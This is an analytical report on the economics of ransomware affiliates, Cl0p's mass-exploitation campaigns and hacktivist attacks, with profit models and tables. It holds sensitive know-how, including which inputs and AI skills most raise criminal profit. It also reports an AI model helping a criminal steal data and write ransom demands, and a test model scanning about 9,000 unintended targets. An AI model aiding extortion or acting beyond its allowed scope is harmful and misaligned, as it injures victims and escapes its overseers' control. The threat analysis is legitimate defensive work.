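Affiliates usually keep 70% to 80% of a ransom, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). In court papers charging the alleged leader of LockBit in 2024, the US Department of Justice put his usual share at 20% and the affiliate's at 80%. The shares advertised on forums vary more, from 70% at a small group called ShadowByt3$ to 80% at DragonForce and 90% at The Gentlemen.

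Affiliates' share of the ransom rises when operators compete, because affiliates can leave and take their skills with them. An affiliate who moves from an 80% deal to a 90% one earns 12.5% more from the same attacks. An operator that raises the share by that much keeps half as much of each ransom, so it needs twice as much ransom in total to earn what it did before. Operators with low fixed costs can accept a smaller cut more easily. A group with nine core members and little to maintain beyond a leak site and a messaging account can cover its costs with 10%, while one with a large salaried staff might not be able to.

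Group-IB traces The Gentlemen's origin to a dispute over an unpaid $48,000 commission at Qilin, where the founder had led a crew of affiliates. Researchers at Nord Security say the founder took the complaint to a criminal forum, lost, and then used the 90% offer to lure former colleagues away.

An affiliate's expected income depends on both the share an operator promises and how reliably the operator pays it. An affiliate promised 90% by an operator who cheats one time in five can expect 72% on average, which is less than an honest operator's 80%. Group-IB describes operators who withheld payments or disappeared with their affiliates' money, and a forum post collected by Flare accuses some members of Black Basta of taking ransoms without supplying a working decryption tool. Black Basta's chat logs later leaked, and the group broke up in early 2025 after an internal conflict.

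An affiliate can also stop working with operators and keep the whole ransom instead of 80% of it. This earns the affiliate more unless the operator's brand and services raise the expected ransom by more than a quarter. A known name may well do that, since victims are more likely to pay a group with a record of restoring files.

### Where the affiliate's time goes

Coveware advises ransomware victims and negotiates for them. In the second quarter of 2026, its responders saw attackers move between machines in 76% of cases and copy data out in the same share, making these the two most common tactics in Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). They saw attackers explore the network in 52% of cases. These are shares of cases, not of working hours, so they don't show which task takes longest. But Coveware describes the intrusions as hands-on work with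 ordinary administration tools, much like Volt Typhoon's, and attackers have to spend time on such work for every victim.

Locking one laptop is rarely worth a ransom, so the affiliate has to put effort into spreading to the servers that the business depends on, with enough permissions to disable them. Destroying the backups first leaves the victim with fewer reasons to refuse to pay. About two-thirds of the large organisations that had data encrypted used backups to help restore it, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026), which summarises a survey by the security company Sophos. Backups often sit on separate systems with their own passwords, so to find them the affiliate has to learn how the victim has arranged its network.

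Negotiation starts after the intrusion and also has to be tailored to each victim. Akira, a group that Group-IB considers unusually good at getting paid, offers a package of decryption, deletion of the stolen data, a report on how it got in and a promise not to return. Its negotiators adjust the price to what the victim can afford and press for quick decisions. A database stolen from LockBit in 2025 contained more than 4,400 messages from negotiations with victims. Someone had to write the gang's side of those conversations, many of which probably ended without payment.

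Staying hidden for a long time is worth little to an affiliate, who gets paid at most once or twice however long the access lasts. Once the affiliate has copied the files and reached the backups, waiting adds nothing to the ransom and gives the victim more time to notice. If the victim had a 3% chance of finding the intruder on any one day, the chance of discovery would be 14% over five days and 60% over thirty.

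An affiliate may lose nothing by being detected if they can lock the machines before anyone responds. Most of the large organisations in the Sophos survey said their firewalls had identified the attack before the ransomware ran, yet about half of those incidents still ended in encryption.

### What victims pay

Payments to criminals are hard to count, and the three main sources measure different things.

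| Source | What it measures | Share of victims who pay | Median payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Its own cases | Slightly over 20% | $400,000 |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Cryptocurrency payments it can trace | 28% | $59,556 |
| Sophos, 2026 | A survey of organisations attacked | 48% of those with encrypted data | $1.54 million (large organisations only) |

Coveware published its figures in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The Chainalysis payment rate comes from TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*, and the Chainalysis median from Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026). The 48% figure comes from Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026).

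The payment rates conflict less than they seem to. Sophos's 48% covers only victims whose data was encrypted, which happened in 56% of attacks. That works out to about 27% of all attacks, close to the Chainalysis figure for all victims. Coveware's rate is lower, perhaps because its clients have hired experts who generally advise against paying.

Estimates differ on whether victims have become less willing to pay. According to Chainalysis, the share that paid fell from 62.8% in 2024 to 28% in 2025. Coveware's rate was already between 25% and 36% in 2024, so it has fallen much less. Sophos found that 48% paid, close to a four-year average of about 50%. The falling and stable rates could both be right if victims with locked files pay about as often as before, while criminals have added many cases in which they only threaten to publish data.

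Coveware's median is almost seven times Chainalysis's. Companies that hire a specialist firm like Coveware are probably larger than the average victim, so they have more money to lose.

Average ransom payments can vary widely from quarter to quarter. Coveware's average rose from $680,081 in the first quarter of 2026 to $1,880,612 in the second, then fell to $1,025,278 in the third. Its median moved in the opposite direction, falling from $300,750 to $150,000 and then rising to $400,000. Coveware attributes the second quarter's jump in the average to a few very large payments, many of them from law firms whose clients' files the Silent Ransom Group had threatened to publish.

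### One affiliate's budget

Let *A* be the price of access, *T* the cost of tools and *L* the cost of labour. If *e* is the chance that the attack gets as far as encryption or extortion, *q* the chance that the victim then pays, *R* the ransom and *s* the affiliate's share of it, the expected profit from one victim is

*e* × *q* × *R* × *s* − (*A* + *T* + *L*).

Only some of these inputs have good sources. Access costs $6,400, based on RAMP's average. Tools come to $500 because Flare estimates that someone with a few hundred dollars can now obtain malware that used to need a development team. Labour is a guess of ten working days at $500 a day, which is between i-Soon's $50 and the $2,000 that Rodriguez and colleagues used for Google's experts.

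Sophos found that 34% of small organisations and 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped attacks before encryption or extortion. That puts an attack's chance of reaching either stage at 54% to 66%, with a midpoint of 60%. The true chance is probably lower, because surveyed organisations can't report break-ins that failed before anyone noticed them. Coveware's third-quarter figures give a 20% chance that the victim pays and a ransom of $400,000, of which the affiliate keeps 80%.

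The affiliate then expects to receive 0.6 × 0.2 × $400,000 × 0.8 = $38,400 per victim and to spend $11,900, for a profit of $26,500 before laundering fees. The next table changes one input at a time, first lower, then higher. The 15% chance of payment in the table is Coveware's second-quarter rate for thefts without encryption, and the $1,025,278 ransom is Coveware's average payment in the third quarter.

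| Input | Baseline | At the lower figure, profit is | At the higher figure, profit is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of access | $6,400 | $32,500 (access at $439) | −$80,400 (access at $113,275) |
| Labour | $5,000 | $31,000 (at $50 a day) | $11,500 (at $2,000 a day) |
| Chance of reaching encryption or extortion | 60% | $22,700 (at 54%) | $30,300 (at 66%) |
| Chance of payment | 20% | $16,900 (at 15%) | $80,300 (at 48%) |
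| Ransom | $400,000 | −$6,200 (at $59,556) | $86,500 (at $1,025,278) |
| Affiliate's share | 80% | $21,700 (at 70%) | $31,300 (at 90%) |

The affiliate's profit depends most on the size of the ransom and the chance of payment. The exception is when access costs $113,275, which would cause a loss, but no sensible affiliate would pay that much for a victim of this size. A 10% change in either the ransom or the chance of payment changes the profit by $3,840, compared with $640 for a 10% change in the price of access and $500 for the same change in labour costs. Cheap access helps, but with these figures the attack would still break even at an access price of $32,900.

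Spending even $113,275 on an attack can be worthwhile if the victim is large enough. With the $1.54 million that large organisations typically pay and a 54% chance of a successful intrusion, the affiliate's expected income rises to about $133,000. This is consistent with the two markets that Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes: cheap, high-volume attacks on medium-sized companies and expensive, targeted attacks on large enterprises.

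The operator's cut is also the affiliate's largest expense. It averages $9,600 per victim, counting failed attacks, or 45% of the affiliate's total expenses. Access accounts for 30%, labour for 23% and tools for 2%. Weaponization was the most expensive phase in Google's survey, but an affiliate pays most of the cost of writing malware through the operator's cut, and only when a victim pays the ransom.

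In the budget, each victim who reaches the extortion stage yields an average of $80,000, which can be roughly checked against public figures. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports 7,551 victims between April 2025 and March 2026. The victims criminals name in public are mostly those who refused to pay. If the 7,551 were the 72% who refused, there would have been about 10,500 victims in all. The $820 million that Chainalysis traced would then average about $78,000 per victim. The two periods overlap only partly and criminals post false claims, so the close match is partly luck, but the budget seems to be the right order of magnitude.

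An affiliate's income would also vary widely around the average. Only 12% of these attacks end in a payment, so an affiliate who attacked ten victims would have a 28% chance of earning nothing. That helps explain why some criminals prefer to be brokers, who earn less but get paid in advance.

### More groups, and attacks without encryption

In the third quarter of 2026, 117 ransomware groups claimed at least one victim, up from 91 in the second, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). The ten largest accounted for 49% of the victims, down from 71% at the start of the year. Some of the new groups are former affiliates who set up on their own, as The Gentlemen did.

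Other criminals work without a group name. Coveware calls them lone wolves, and they accounted for 13% of its cases in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 6% in the third. Data from one company over three quarters can't establish a trend, and the third-quarter drop is a reason not to assume that affiliates are steadily abandoning operators.

Many attackers now steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything. They avoid the slow work of preparing to lock a whole network, and backups can't stop them from publishing the data. The Silent Ransom Group often doesn't break into the network either. Its members phone law firm staff, posing as IT support, and some have walked into offices and copied files from the computers there.

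Fewer victims pay when criminals steal data without encrypting it. Only 15% of Coveware's clients paid in such cases in the second quarter of 2026. A company that pays for decryption can check whether it works, but nobody can prove that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file. When British police raided LockBit in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete.

On this budget, theft can still be attractive, especially to someone working alone. With a 15% chance of payment and no operator to share with, the expected income is 0.6 × 0.15 × $400,000 = $36,000 per victim, only $2,400 less than the affiliate expects from the usual arrangement. At $500 a day, saving five days of work would more than make up the difference.

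The saving can be much smaller if time limits the attacker. Someone who needs ten days per victim can attack 25 victims a year, for an expected profit of $662,500. The lone thief would match that profit at about nine days per victim, because he could use the time saved for more attacks.

This comparison is too favourable to theft because the baseline's 20% payment rate covers all of Coveware's cases, including thefts, and victims of encryption pay more often. If 48% of them pay, as Sophos found, the lone thief would have to finish each attack in about three and a half days to match the income from encryption. The comparison also assumes that an unknown criminal can frighten victims as effectively as a famous gang.

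Attackers still use encryption. In Sophos' latest survey, the proportion of attacks in which it succeeded rose from 50% to 56%, and the security company Black Kite found that it was still the main way of putting pressure on victims. In Coveware's own cases, however, the share involving encryption or other disruption fell from 58% in the first quarter of 2026 to 42% in the second. Even so, Coveware expects some criminals to return to encryption because it gets more victims to pay, and crews to keep shrinking to save on overheads (*Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite*, 2026).

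### What AI has changed so far

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal it calls GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break in, chose which files to take, read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data and encrypted nothing. With an AI model, one attacker could therefore do the work of an affiliate and a negotiator without an operator's malware. Most victims of data theft refuse to pay, so Anthropic's account is better evidence of how much work the model did than of how much money the criminal made.

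Later cases involve narrower uses of AI. Group-IB reports that The Gentlemen used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to develop ransomware, and other tools to build their management panel. Check Point found no evidence that AI had carried out the group's attacks. Help with development lowers an operator's fixed costs, which may be one reason so many small groups have been able to start.

Other criminals use AI on the stolen data. In March 2026 a group called SnowTeam opened Leak Bazaar, a marketplace that automatically sorts stolen corporate files into categories such as financial reports and sells them repeatedly. Sales like these bring in some money even when the victim refuses to pay. Group-IB says criminals also search stolen files for the victim's cyber insurance policy and use it to set the ransom. Chainalysis thinks more targeted threats, based on what criminals find in the data, may have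 helped raise the median payment.

In July 2026 researchers identified JadePuffer, which they believe to be the first ransomware attack driven entirely by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). The article's suggestion that AI may also explain the record number of attacks between July and September is speculative. The count consists of 2,627 claims by criminals, of which victims had confirmed 247, and the growing number of groups could explain an increase without AI.

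In the invented affiliate's budget, a model that did all the labour for free would raise the profit per victim by $5,000, or 19%. A model that raised the chance of payment from 20% to 25% by writing better threats would add $9,600, or 36%. Affiliates who want more profit per victim should therefore care more about negotiation than about saving labour.

But labour also limits how many victims one person can attack. Halving the labour per attack to five days would let the affiliate attack 50 victims a year instead of 25 and raise the expected annual profit from $662,500 to $1.45 million. This assumes that the affiliate can find enough access to buy and isn't deterred by the attention that more attacks would attract. Some experts in the workshop on AI misuse doubted this.

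Finding new software flaws would help this affiliate least. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system with Claude Mythos Preview at about $20,000. That is roughly three times RAMP's average price for access to a network. An affiliate targeting one company has little reason to pay that much, but a group like Cl0p, which uses the same flaw against many victims at once, might consider it cheap.

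## Mass exploitation: one flaw, thousands of victims

A ransomware affiliate usually breaks into one company at a time. Cl0p, a Russian-speaking criminal group, has repeatedly stolen data from a hundred or more organisations in a single campaign by attacking a program they all used. This is mass exploitation, the use of one software flaw against every reachable victim in a short time. The FBI and CISA's joint advisory *#StopRansomware* (2023) reports that Cl0p has also run ransomware-as-a-service, worked as an affiliate for other operators, and both sold and bought access to networks.

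Its largest campaign, in May 2023, exploited a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a Progress Software program that companies and governments use to exchange files.

### Two years of preparation for one weekend

Kroll's *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023) traces the campaign back almost two years. Kroll investigated the thefts for victims and found in their server logs that someone had queried MOVEit servers in July 2021 to learn which organisation each belonged to. The commands ran slowly enough that a person had probably typed them by hand. In April 2022 the same kind of query reached two organisations within 24 seconds, which suggests an automated tool. The queries resumed for about 20 hours on 15 and 16 May 2023, and again for less than 22 minutes on 22 May. Kroll thinks they helped Cl0p catalogue its victims.

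The mass theft began on 27 May, at the start of a US holiday weekend. An automated attack installed a backdoor built specifically for MOVEit that could download its stored files. Progress warned its customers on 30 May and released a fix the next day. Insurance Journal (2023) quotes a CISA official as saying that many organisations installed the fix before the hackers could exploit the flaw. Cl0p had about four days before the fix came out, so a slower tool would have reached fewer victims.

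Kroll is highly confident that the exploit existed by July 2021. The evidence that Cl0p was already using it is weaker, because it relies partly on an internet address that investigators had linked to the group's attempted attacks on another program that month.

Keeping an exploit unused for so long is risky because the software's maker may find the flaw. If the chance of that were 20% each year, the attacker would have about a one-in-three chance of losing the exploit over 22 months. Kroll believes that Cl0p had the MOVEit exploit ready when it attacked GoAnywhere, another file-transfer program, in early 2023, and that it chose to run the campaigns one after the other.

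A shortage of labour could explain that choice. The FBI and CISA report that Cl0p claimed to have taken data from about 130 GoAnywhere victims in ten days. It then spent several weeks going through the data and sending ransom notes, so it would have had to put off processing data from a second campaign.

### Too many victims to negotiate with

In the GoAnywhere campaign, Cl0p wrote to senior executives, whom it had probably identified from public sources. After the MOVEit campaign, it instead posted a notice telling the program's users to email it. The group offered to prove that it had their data and to discuss a price, and threatened to name anyone who stayed silent. This saved Cl0p from having to find a contact at each victim, and meant it could concentrate on organisations worried enough to write.

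Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) describes groups that don't negotiate, because negotiators cost money. They automatically encrypt internet-connected storage devices and ask for a fairly low fixed price. A fixed price would have suited Cl0p poorly, since its victims ranged from educational institutions to large insurers. Arete's *Q3 2023 Crimeware Report* (2023) found that Cl0p targeted high-revenue businesses and demanded far more than the other major groups, whose first demands were below $1 million.

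The number of attacks attributed to Cl0p kept rising for weeks after the theft. NCC Group's *Monthly Threat Pulse June 2023* (2023) counted 2 in May and 90 in June, and the July *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2023) counted 171. Cl0p may have delayed naming some victims deliberately, since naming them gradually keeps a campaign in the news. It may also have struggled to keep track of what it had stolen. According to Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, Cl0p said it had deleted all the data it took from governments, then listed the British and Irish communications regulators as victims in July. That could have been a mistake, but Cl0p could equally have lied about deleting the data.

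### What MOVEit earned per victim

By June 2024 Emsisoft had counted 2,773 affected organisations and about 95.8 million affected people, counting some people more than once. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 84% of known victims were affected through a supplier, such as a contractor that handled their pension records, rather than through a server of their own. That leaves about 440 organisations exposed by their own use of MOVEit.

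In July 2023 Coveware estimated that Cl0p might earn $75–100 million from the campaign. It later estimated that about 2.5% of affected organisations paid. The proceeds per victim depend heavily on which organisations are counted as victims.

| Proceeds divided among | Number | Proceeds each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All affected organisations | 2,773 | $27,000–$36,000 |
| Organisations affected directly | About 440 | $170,000–$227,000 |
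| Organisations that paid | About 70 | $1.1–$1.4 million |

None of these figures is reliable. The $75–100 million was a forecast, made while Cl0p was still negotiating, and Coveware's payment statistics come only from cases it handled. Its estimates are also hard to reconcile. In 2023 it expected the money to come from a "small handful" of victims, each paying several times the average ransom of $740,144. If "several" means three, 34 to 45 payers would produce the whole sum, and a larger multiple would require fewer.

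The average across all affected organisations is close to the $38,400 the hypothetical ransomware affiliate expected from each victim. Cl0p's advantage was its lower costs. Coveware's example price for a zero-day is $500,000. At that price, the MOVEit exploit would have cost about $180 per affected organisation, while an affiliate might pay a broker $6,400 for access to one network.

Cl0p also avoided most of the work that takes up an affiliate's time. A file-transfer server already holds files that an organisation considers important enough to send securely, so the thief has little reason to explore the rest of the network. The FBI and CISA report that investigators found no sign of Cl0p moving from GoAnywhere servers into victims' networks. But Redscan's *MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability* says Kroll saw some attackers use the MOVEit flaw to move further into victims' networks.

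Stealth mattered mainly before the theft, when discovery could have led Progress to fix the flaw. Once the mass theft began, speed mattered more. Most of the technical cost therefore came from obtaining the exploit, building reliable tools around it and choosing when to attack, while most of the later cost came from handling the data and the victims. Cisco Talos' *Talos IR Q2 2023 Quarterly Recap* (2023) calls it highly unusual for a ransomware group to use zero-days so consistently.

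### Do victims still pay?

Cl0p has since attacked Cleo, another maker of file-transfer software; Oracle E-Business Suite, which large companies use to run their finances and operations; and Windchill, which manufacturers use to manage product designs. The payment rates in the table are Coveware's. The Oracle count comes from ReliaQuest's *Threat Spotlight Ransomware and Cyber Extortion in Q4 2025* and covers all the organisations Cl0p listed that quarter. The latest Windchill count comes from *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign* (Kovacs, 2026).

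| Campaign | Organisations | Share that paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accellion, 2020–21 | More than 100 affected | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 affected | About 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 affected | About 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred affected | No payments recorded by Coveware |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | 116 listed by Cl0p | Among the lowest, no figure given |
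| Windchill, 2026 | More than 40 named by Cl0p | No estimate yet |

The payment rate probably fell less than the drop from 20% to 2.5% suggests. If all 70 or so MOVEit payers were among the 440 organisations affected directly, they made up about 16% of that group, not far below the GoAnywhere rate. More organisations may have paid in the MOVEit campaign than in the previous two combined.

Cleo is better evidence of a decline, but the absence of payments among Coveware's cases doesn't mean nobody paid. If Coveware had handled 20 cases and 5% of all victims paid, it would still have had a 36% chance of seeing no payments. Coveware also notes that the Cleo data wasn't very sensitive, which gave victims less reason to pay.

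That explanation doesn't fit the Oracle campaign, where the stolen data was often sensitive and victims generally couldn't reconstruct what Cl0p had taken. Coveware says those conditions would have led many victims to pay in 2021, yet the campaign produced some of the lowest engagement of any Cl0p operation. Coveware thinks victims have learned that paying doesn't remove their duty to report a breach, protect them from lawsuits or guarantee that the thieves will delete the data.

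A case from June 2026 supports the last point. A group called Icarus stole customer records from many organisations through Klue, a software supplier. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group had kept the victims' names and samples of the data, according to Coveware. Across all of Coveware's cases of theft without encryption, about 25% of victims paid in the last quarter of 2025 and 15% in the second quarter of 2026. The rate varies from quarter to quarter, so the latest fall may not last.

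Rival criminals seem to think Cl0p made money from its Oracle campaign. Palmer (2026), in *ShinyHunters Claim Hack of Rival Ransomware Gang Clop*, reports that ShinyHunters defaced Cl0p's leak site and claimed to have stolen its operational data. According to DCOD's *ShinyHunters pirate son rival Clop et lui réclame une rançon* (2026), ShinyHunters says it found the Oracle flaw first and demanded an eight-figure sum as compensation. It also claims to have proof of ransoms paid in the campaign. Nobody has verified this, and ShinyHunters has an obvious reason to exaggerate while it is extorting Cl0p, but such records would be better evidence than any outside estimate. The dispute also suggests that these groups highly value a good exploit.

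Cl0p still uses this method. LeMagIT's *Cl0p revient avec une nouvelle campagne d'exploitation de vulnérabilité* (2026) reports that PTC, the maker of Windchill, warned of the flaw on 17 June, after attackers had begun exploiting it. The first extortion emails appeared on 20 July. They seem to come from hacked accounts and go to hundreds of people inside each organisation, according to The Hacker News' *Cl0p Affiliates Target Internet-Exposed PTC Windchill and FlexPLM with Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). Mass emailing takes less work than identifying the right executives, and it makes it harder for management to keep the theft quiet.

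Mass exploitation can be profitable even if almost every victim refuses to pay. A hypothetical campaign with 120 victims, a $500,000 exploit and $2,000 of other costs per victim would cost $740,000. If each payment is $1 million, the campaign breaks even when about 0.6% of victims pay. If each victim has a 2% chance of paying, the expected profit is $1.66 million. At 1%, it is $460,000, but there is a 30% chance that nobody pays and the group loses the full $740,000. A group with savings from earlier campaigns can take that risk more easily than a new one.

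### When a state does the same

The hackers behind the 2021 attacks on Exchange email servers, whom the White House linked to China, also used zero-days to break into servers in many countries. Like Cl0p, they needed working exploits and a way to use them on many servers before customers installed a fix. Their costs differed from Cl0p's after the break-in. A state that wants intelligence doesn't need the victim's cooperation, so it can do without negotiators and has no reason to care whether companies pay ransoms. But it still has to find the useful messages in the mail it steals.

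Mass exploitation is also harder to keep secret. Hundreds of thousands of Exchange servers were at risk worldwide, so many organisations could notice an attack and report it. An intelligence service that wants to stay in a few networks for years would normally do better to use such a flaw sparingly. It has less reason for restraint once it expects a fix, because the exploit will soon lose most of its value anyway. A backdoor installed before the fix may keep working afterwards, so the service can choose among its victims later, as the SolarWinds intruders did.

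### Which AI skills would help most

In the hypothetical campaign, free labour would save $240,000 and a free exploit would save $500,000. Doubling the number of victims would add about $2.2 million to the expected profit, and raising the share who pay from 2% to 3% would add $1.2 million. An AI model would therefore help more by finding further flaws to exploit, reaching more servers before the flaw is fixed, or making the threats more persuasive than by cutting costs.

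Finding flaws comes first, since each campaign uses one up. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found that confirmed attacks clustered around a few kinds of flaw. The most common was unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from data it shouldn't trust. Several prominent ransomware campaigns exploited this kind of flaw, or bypassed login checks, in products such as file-transfer systems. Such business software is therefore a better test for this threat than arbitrary programs. The test should still cover several kinds of flaw, because the one in MOVEit was of a different kind, which let attackers send their own commands to the program's database.

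Automating an exploit reliably is a separate skill. An exploit that works once in a laboratory may fail on servers with other versions or settings. A few failures mattered little during the theft itself, but a single conspicuous one during the two years of preparation could have exposed the flaw and ended the campaign. A test should therefore run the exploit against many differently configured servers and record crashes and alerts as well as the success rate.

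Sorting the data quickly would remove the delay of several weeks before Cl0p can make specific threats, and might let it run two campaigns at once. But it may not persuade many more victims to pay, since the Oracle data was already sensitive and most victims apparently still refused. Criminals may benefit most from using a sorting model to find the few organisations with both money and an unusually damaging secret.

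The evidence from 2026 is stronger on what AI models can do than on criminals using them for mass exploitation. Coveware by Veeam (2026) warns that organisations have less time to respond because AI is helping people find flaws and develop exploits faster, and it points to Claude Mythos Preview's ability to do both. The warning is about capability, and Coveware sells services to extortion victims. Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti* reports that an unreleased Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets during a security test after failing to reach the intended one. Scanning is much easier than breaking in, and simple tools have long done it at that scale.

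The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) documents criminals using AI against individual targets. The Aurora group already had passwords or another way in, and used an AI agent for hands-on work against each target. This reduces the effort each additional victim takes, whereas Cl0p's model depends on finding a flaw that lets it attack thousands of victims at once. The Hacker News' account of Cl0p's latest mass attack, the Windchill campaign, mentions no use of AI.

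## Hacktivists: cheap attacks and the work of being noticed

Cl0p needs at least a few of its victims to pay, but hacktivists only need people to notice an attack and connect it with a cause. They can therefore use methods that would make no money, such as knocking a town council's website offline for ten minutes. They mostly flood websites with traffic, and less often deface them or publish stolen documents.

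By number of incidents, hacktivists are the most active attackers in Europe. In *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) attribute to them 79% of 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. DDoS attacks made up 91.5% of the hacktivist incidents, claimed intrusions 5.1% and data breaches 3.4%. Only 2% of the hacktivist incidents, or about 77 out of 3,850, disrupted a service, according to ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*.

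The 79% partly reflects how incidents become public. Hacktivists announce their attacks at once, whereas reports of espionage typically appear six months to more than four years later. Espionage accounted for 7.2% of ENISA's incidents, but CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, classed 38% of the activity it recorded in 2025 as espionage or pre-positioning. The 2% is also uncertain because some of the claimed attacks may never have happened and some victims may not have reported short outages.

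### Renting an attack or recruiting a crowd

A simple DDoS attack requires money or volunteers but very little skill. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) cites a rental price of as little as $5 a month. That figure comes from older research, and such a cheap service probably couldn't take down a well-defended site. By comparison, a ransomware affiliate might pay $6,400 for access to one network. Police regularly close DDoS rental services. Boutemeur and colleagues report that an operation by 15 countries shut down 27 of them in October 2024, and a follow-up took six more offline in February 2025.

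Since March 2022, the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) has attacked websites in NATO members and other European countries using DDoSia, a program that volunteers run on their own machines. *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an advisory CISA issued with more than 20 other agencies, gives the best account of who does what. The organisers developed DDoSia, paid for the servers, ran Telegram channels and chose the targets. The agencies place them at a centre set up on behalf of the Kremlin. The volunteers contribute computers and internet connections, and take on some legal risk.

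10alert, a news site that cites Europol, reports that NoName057(16) had more than 4,000 supporters and its own network of several hundred servers, and that it paid participants in cryptocurrency. Particle.news' *Operation Eastwood Disrupts Pro-Russian NoName057(16) Hacktivist Network* also mentions game-like rewards. Most of such a group's costs are therefore fixed. Once the software and servers work, adding a website to the target list adds almost nothing to them, but the organisers have to keep persuading volunteers to take part.

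In July 2025 Europol's Operation Eastwood targeted the servers and the volunteers. Police disrupted more than 100 servers, took most of the group's main infrastructure offline, searched 24 homes and made two arrests, according to Europol's results as republished by Europarabct. They also sent more than 1,000 supporters, including 15 administrators, a warning that they could be legally liable.

The organisers can replace servers, so the warnings may have mattered more. The warnings raised the volunteers' exposure, and the organisers can't easily make up for that risk with small cryptocurrency payments. Arrests can also backfire by giving activists a new grievance. After Spain arrested people linked to DDoSia in 2024, an alliance called the Holy League attacked Spanish targets in retaliation.

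It isn't clear how long Eastwood's effect lasted. CSIS's *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime* calls the operation highly disruptive, "at least temporarily". ENISA's data ends two weeks before the operation began. In December 2025 CISA still listed NoName057(16) among the groups threatening infrastructure, but all the dated attacks in its advisory happened before Eastwood.

### Defacement and the two wars

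To deface a website, an attacker breaks in and replaces its pages with a message. Most defacers use ready-made tools that scan for sites with common, unpatched flaws, so they need little skill and buy almost nothing. They can also hit many sites at once. In May 2022, one attacker defaced about 760 Russian websites by breaking into a single server.

Defacers submit their attacks to public archives, which save a copy of each altered page and give the attackers recognition. Vu, Thomas and colleagues used five of these archives to study the first months of the war in Ukraine. They also used honeypots, which are decoys that look like servers attackers can misuse to flood a victim with traffic. The honeypots recorded 1.7 million attacks worldwide without passing the traffic on. *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2025) later applied the same methods to the war in Gaza.

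| | War in Ukraine | War in Gaza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | January to June 2022 | August 2023 to January 2024 |
| Defacements worldwide | 274,963 | 105,432 |
| Defacements of the two sides' websites | Russia 4,340, Ukraine 1,559 | Israel 1,791, Palestine 25 |
| Highest daily count soon after the war began | Russia 209, Ukraine 69 | Israel almost 140 |
| DDoS attacks seen by the honeypots | About 600 a day | 15–20 times fewer |
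| How quickly activity faded | Defacement in about two weeks, DDoS in about a month | About five defacers still active after three weeks |

Even the initial surges involved few people. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian sites accounted for 14.5% of the world's recorded defacements, up from 0.6% the day before. But one person made 178 of that day's 209 attacks. In the Gaza war, ten defacers made 56% of the attacks on the two sides.

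Many participants had little interest in the politics. About 46% of the defacements in Russia and Ukraine were for amusement or reputation, and fewer than 7% supported either country. The researchers also interviewed two defacers whose teams had attacked opposite sides. One said, "I join fast and leave fast". The other became afraid of arrest after the press reported the attacks, which suggests that Europol's warnings could deter some volunteers.

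Lack of conviction doesn't fully explain the rapid decline, though. In the Gaza war, 31% of the defacements openly supported the Palestinians, and activity still collapsed within weeks.

The IT Army of Ukraine's Telegram channel, which the Ukrainian government asked volunteers to join, followed a similar course. Its organisers posted 3,845 Russian targets in four months. Defacers hit 1.5% of them, while the honeypots recorded DDoS attacks on 31% of the listed internet addresses. From mid-May the organisers posted attack instructions more often, but readers responded about a quarter as much as they had in March.

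The honeypots detect only attacks that bounce traffic off other servers, so they miss traffic that volunteers send straight to a target. The IT Army also gave members its own attack tools, so these figures may understate its contribution.

NoName057(16), by contrast, kept attacking throughout the year ENISA studied. Its targets were mostly not at war, and its organisers were paid staff who gave volunteers software, fresh targets and rewards. The comparison is loose because the two sets of researchers counted different things. Still, it suggests that starting a DDoS campaign takes few resources and that most of the resources for a long one go into keeping people interested.

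### Why leaks are rarer

In a hack-and-leak operation, activists steal private material and publish it for political effect. This can embarrass a government far more than an outage does, but someone first has to get into the right network, find the files and copy them out. The costs of these steps are similar to those of espionage. The intruders may pay for access or servers, and volunteers who know only how to run a DDoS program can't help much.

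People with the necessary skills also have better-paid options. One interviewed defacer reported making $5,000 in a month selling stolen databases and access to hacked systems, more than five times what many of i-Soon's hackers earned. Some groups have turned to extortion. KillSecurity, originally a pro-Russian hacktivist group, opened a ransomware-as-a-service platform in June 2024. A committed activist has to give up this income or find time for both activism and hacking for profit.

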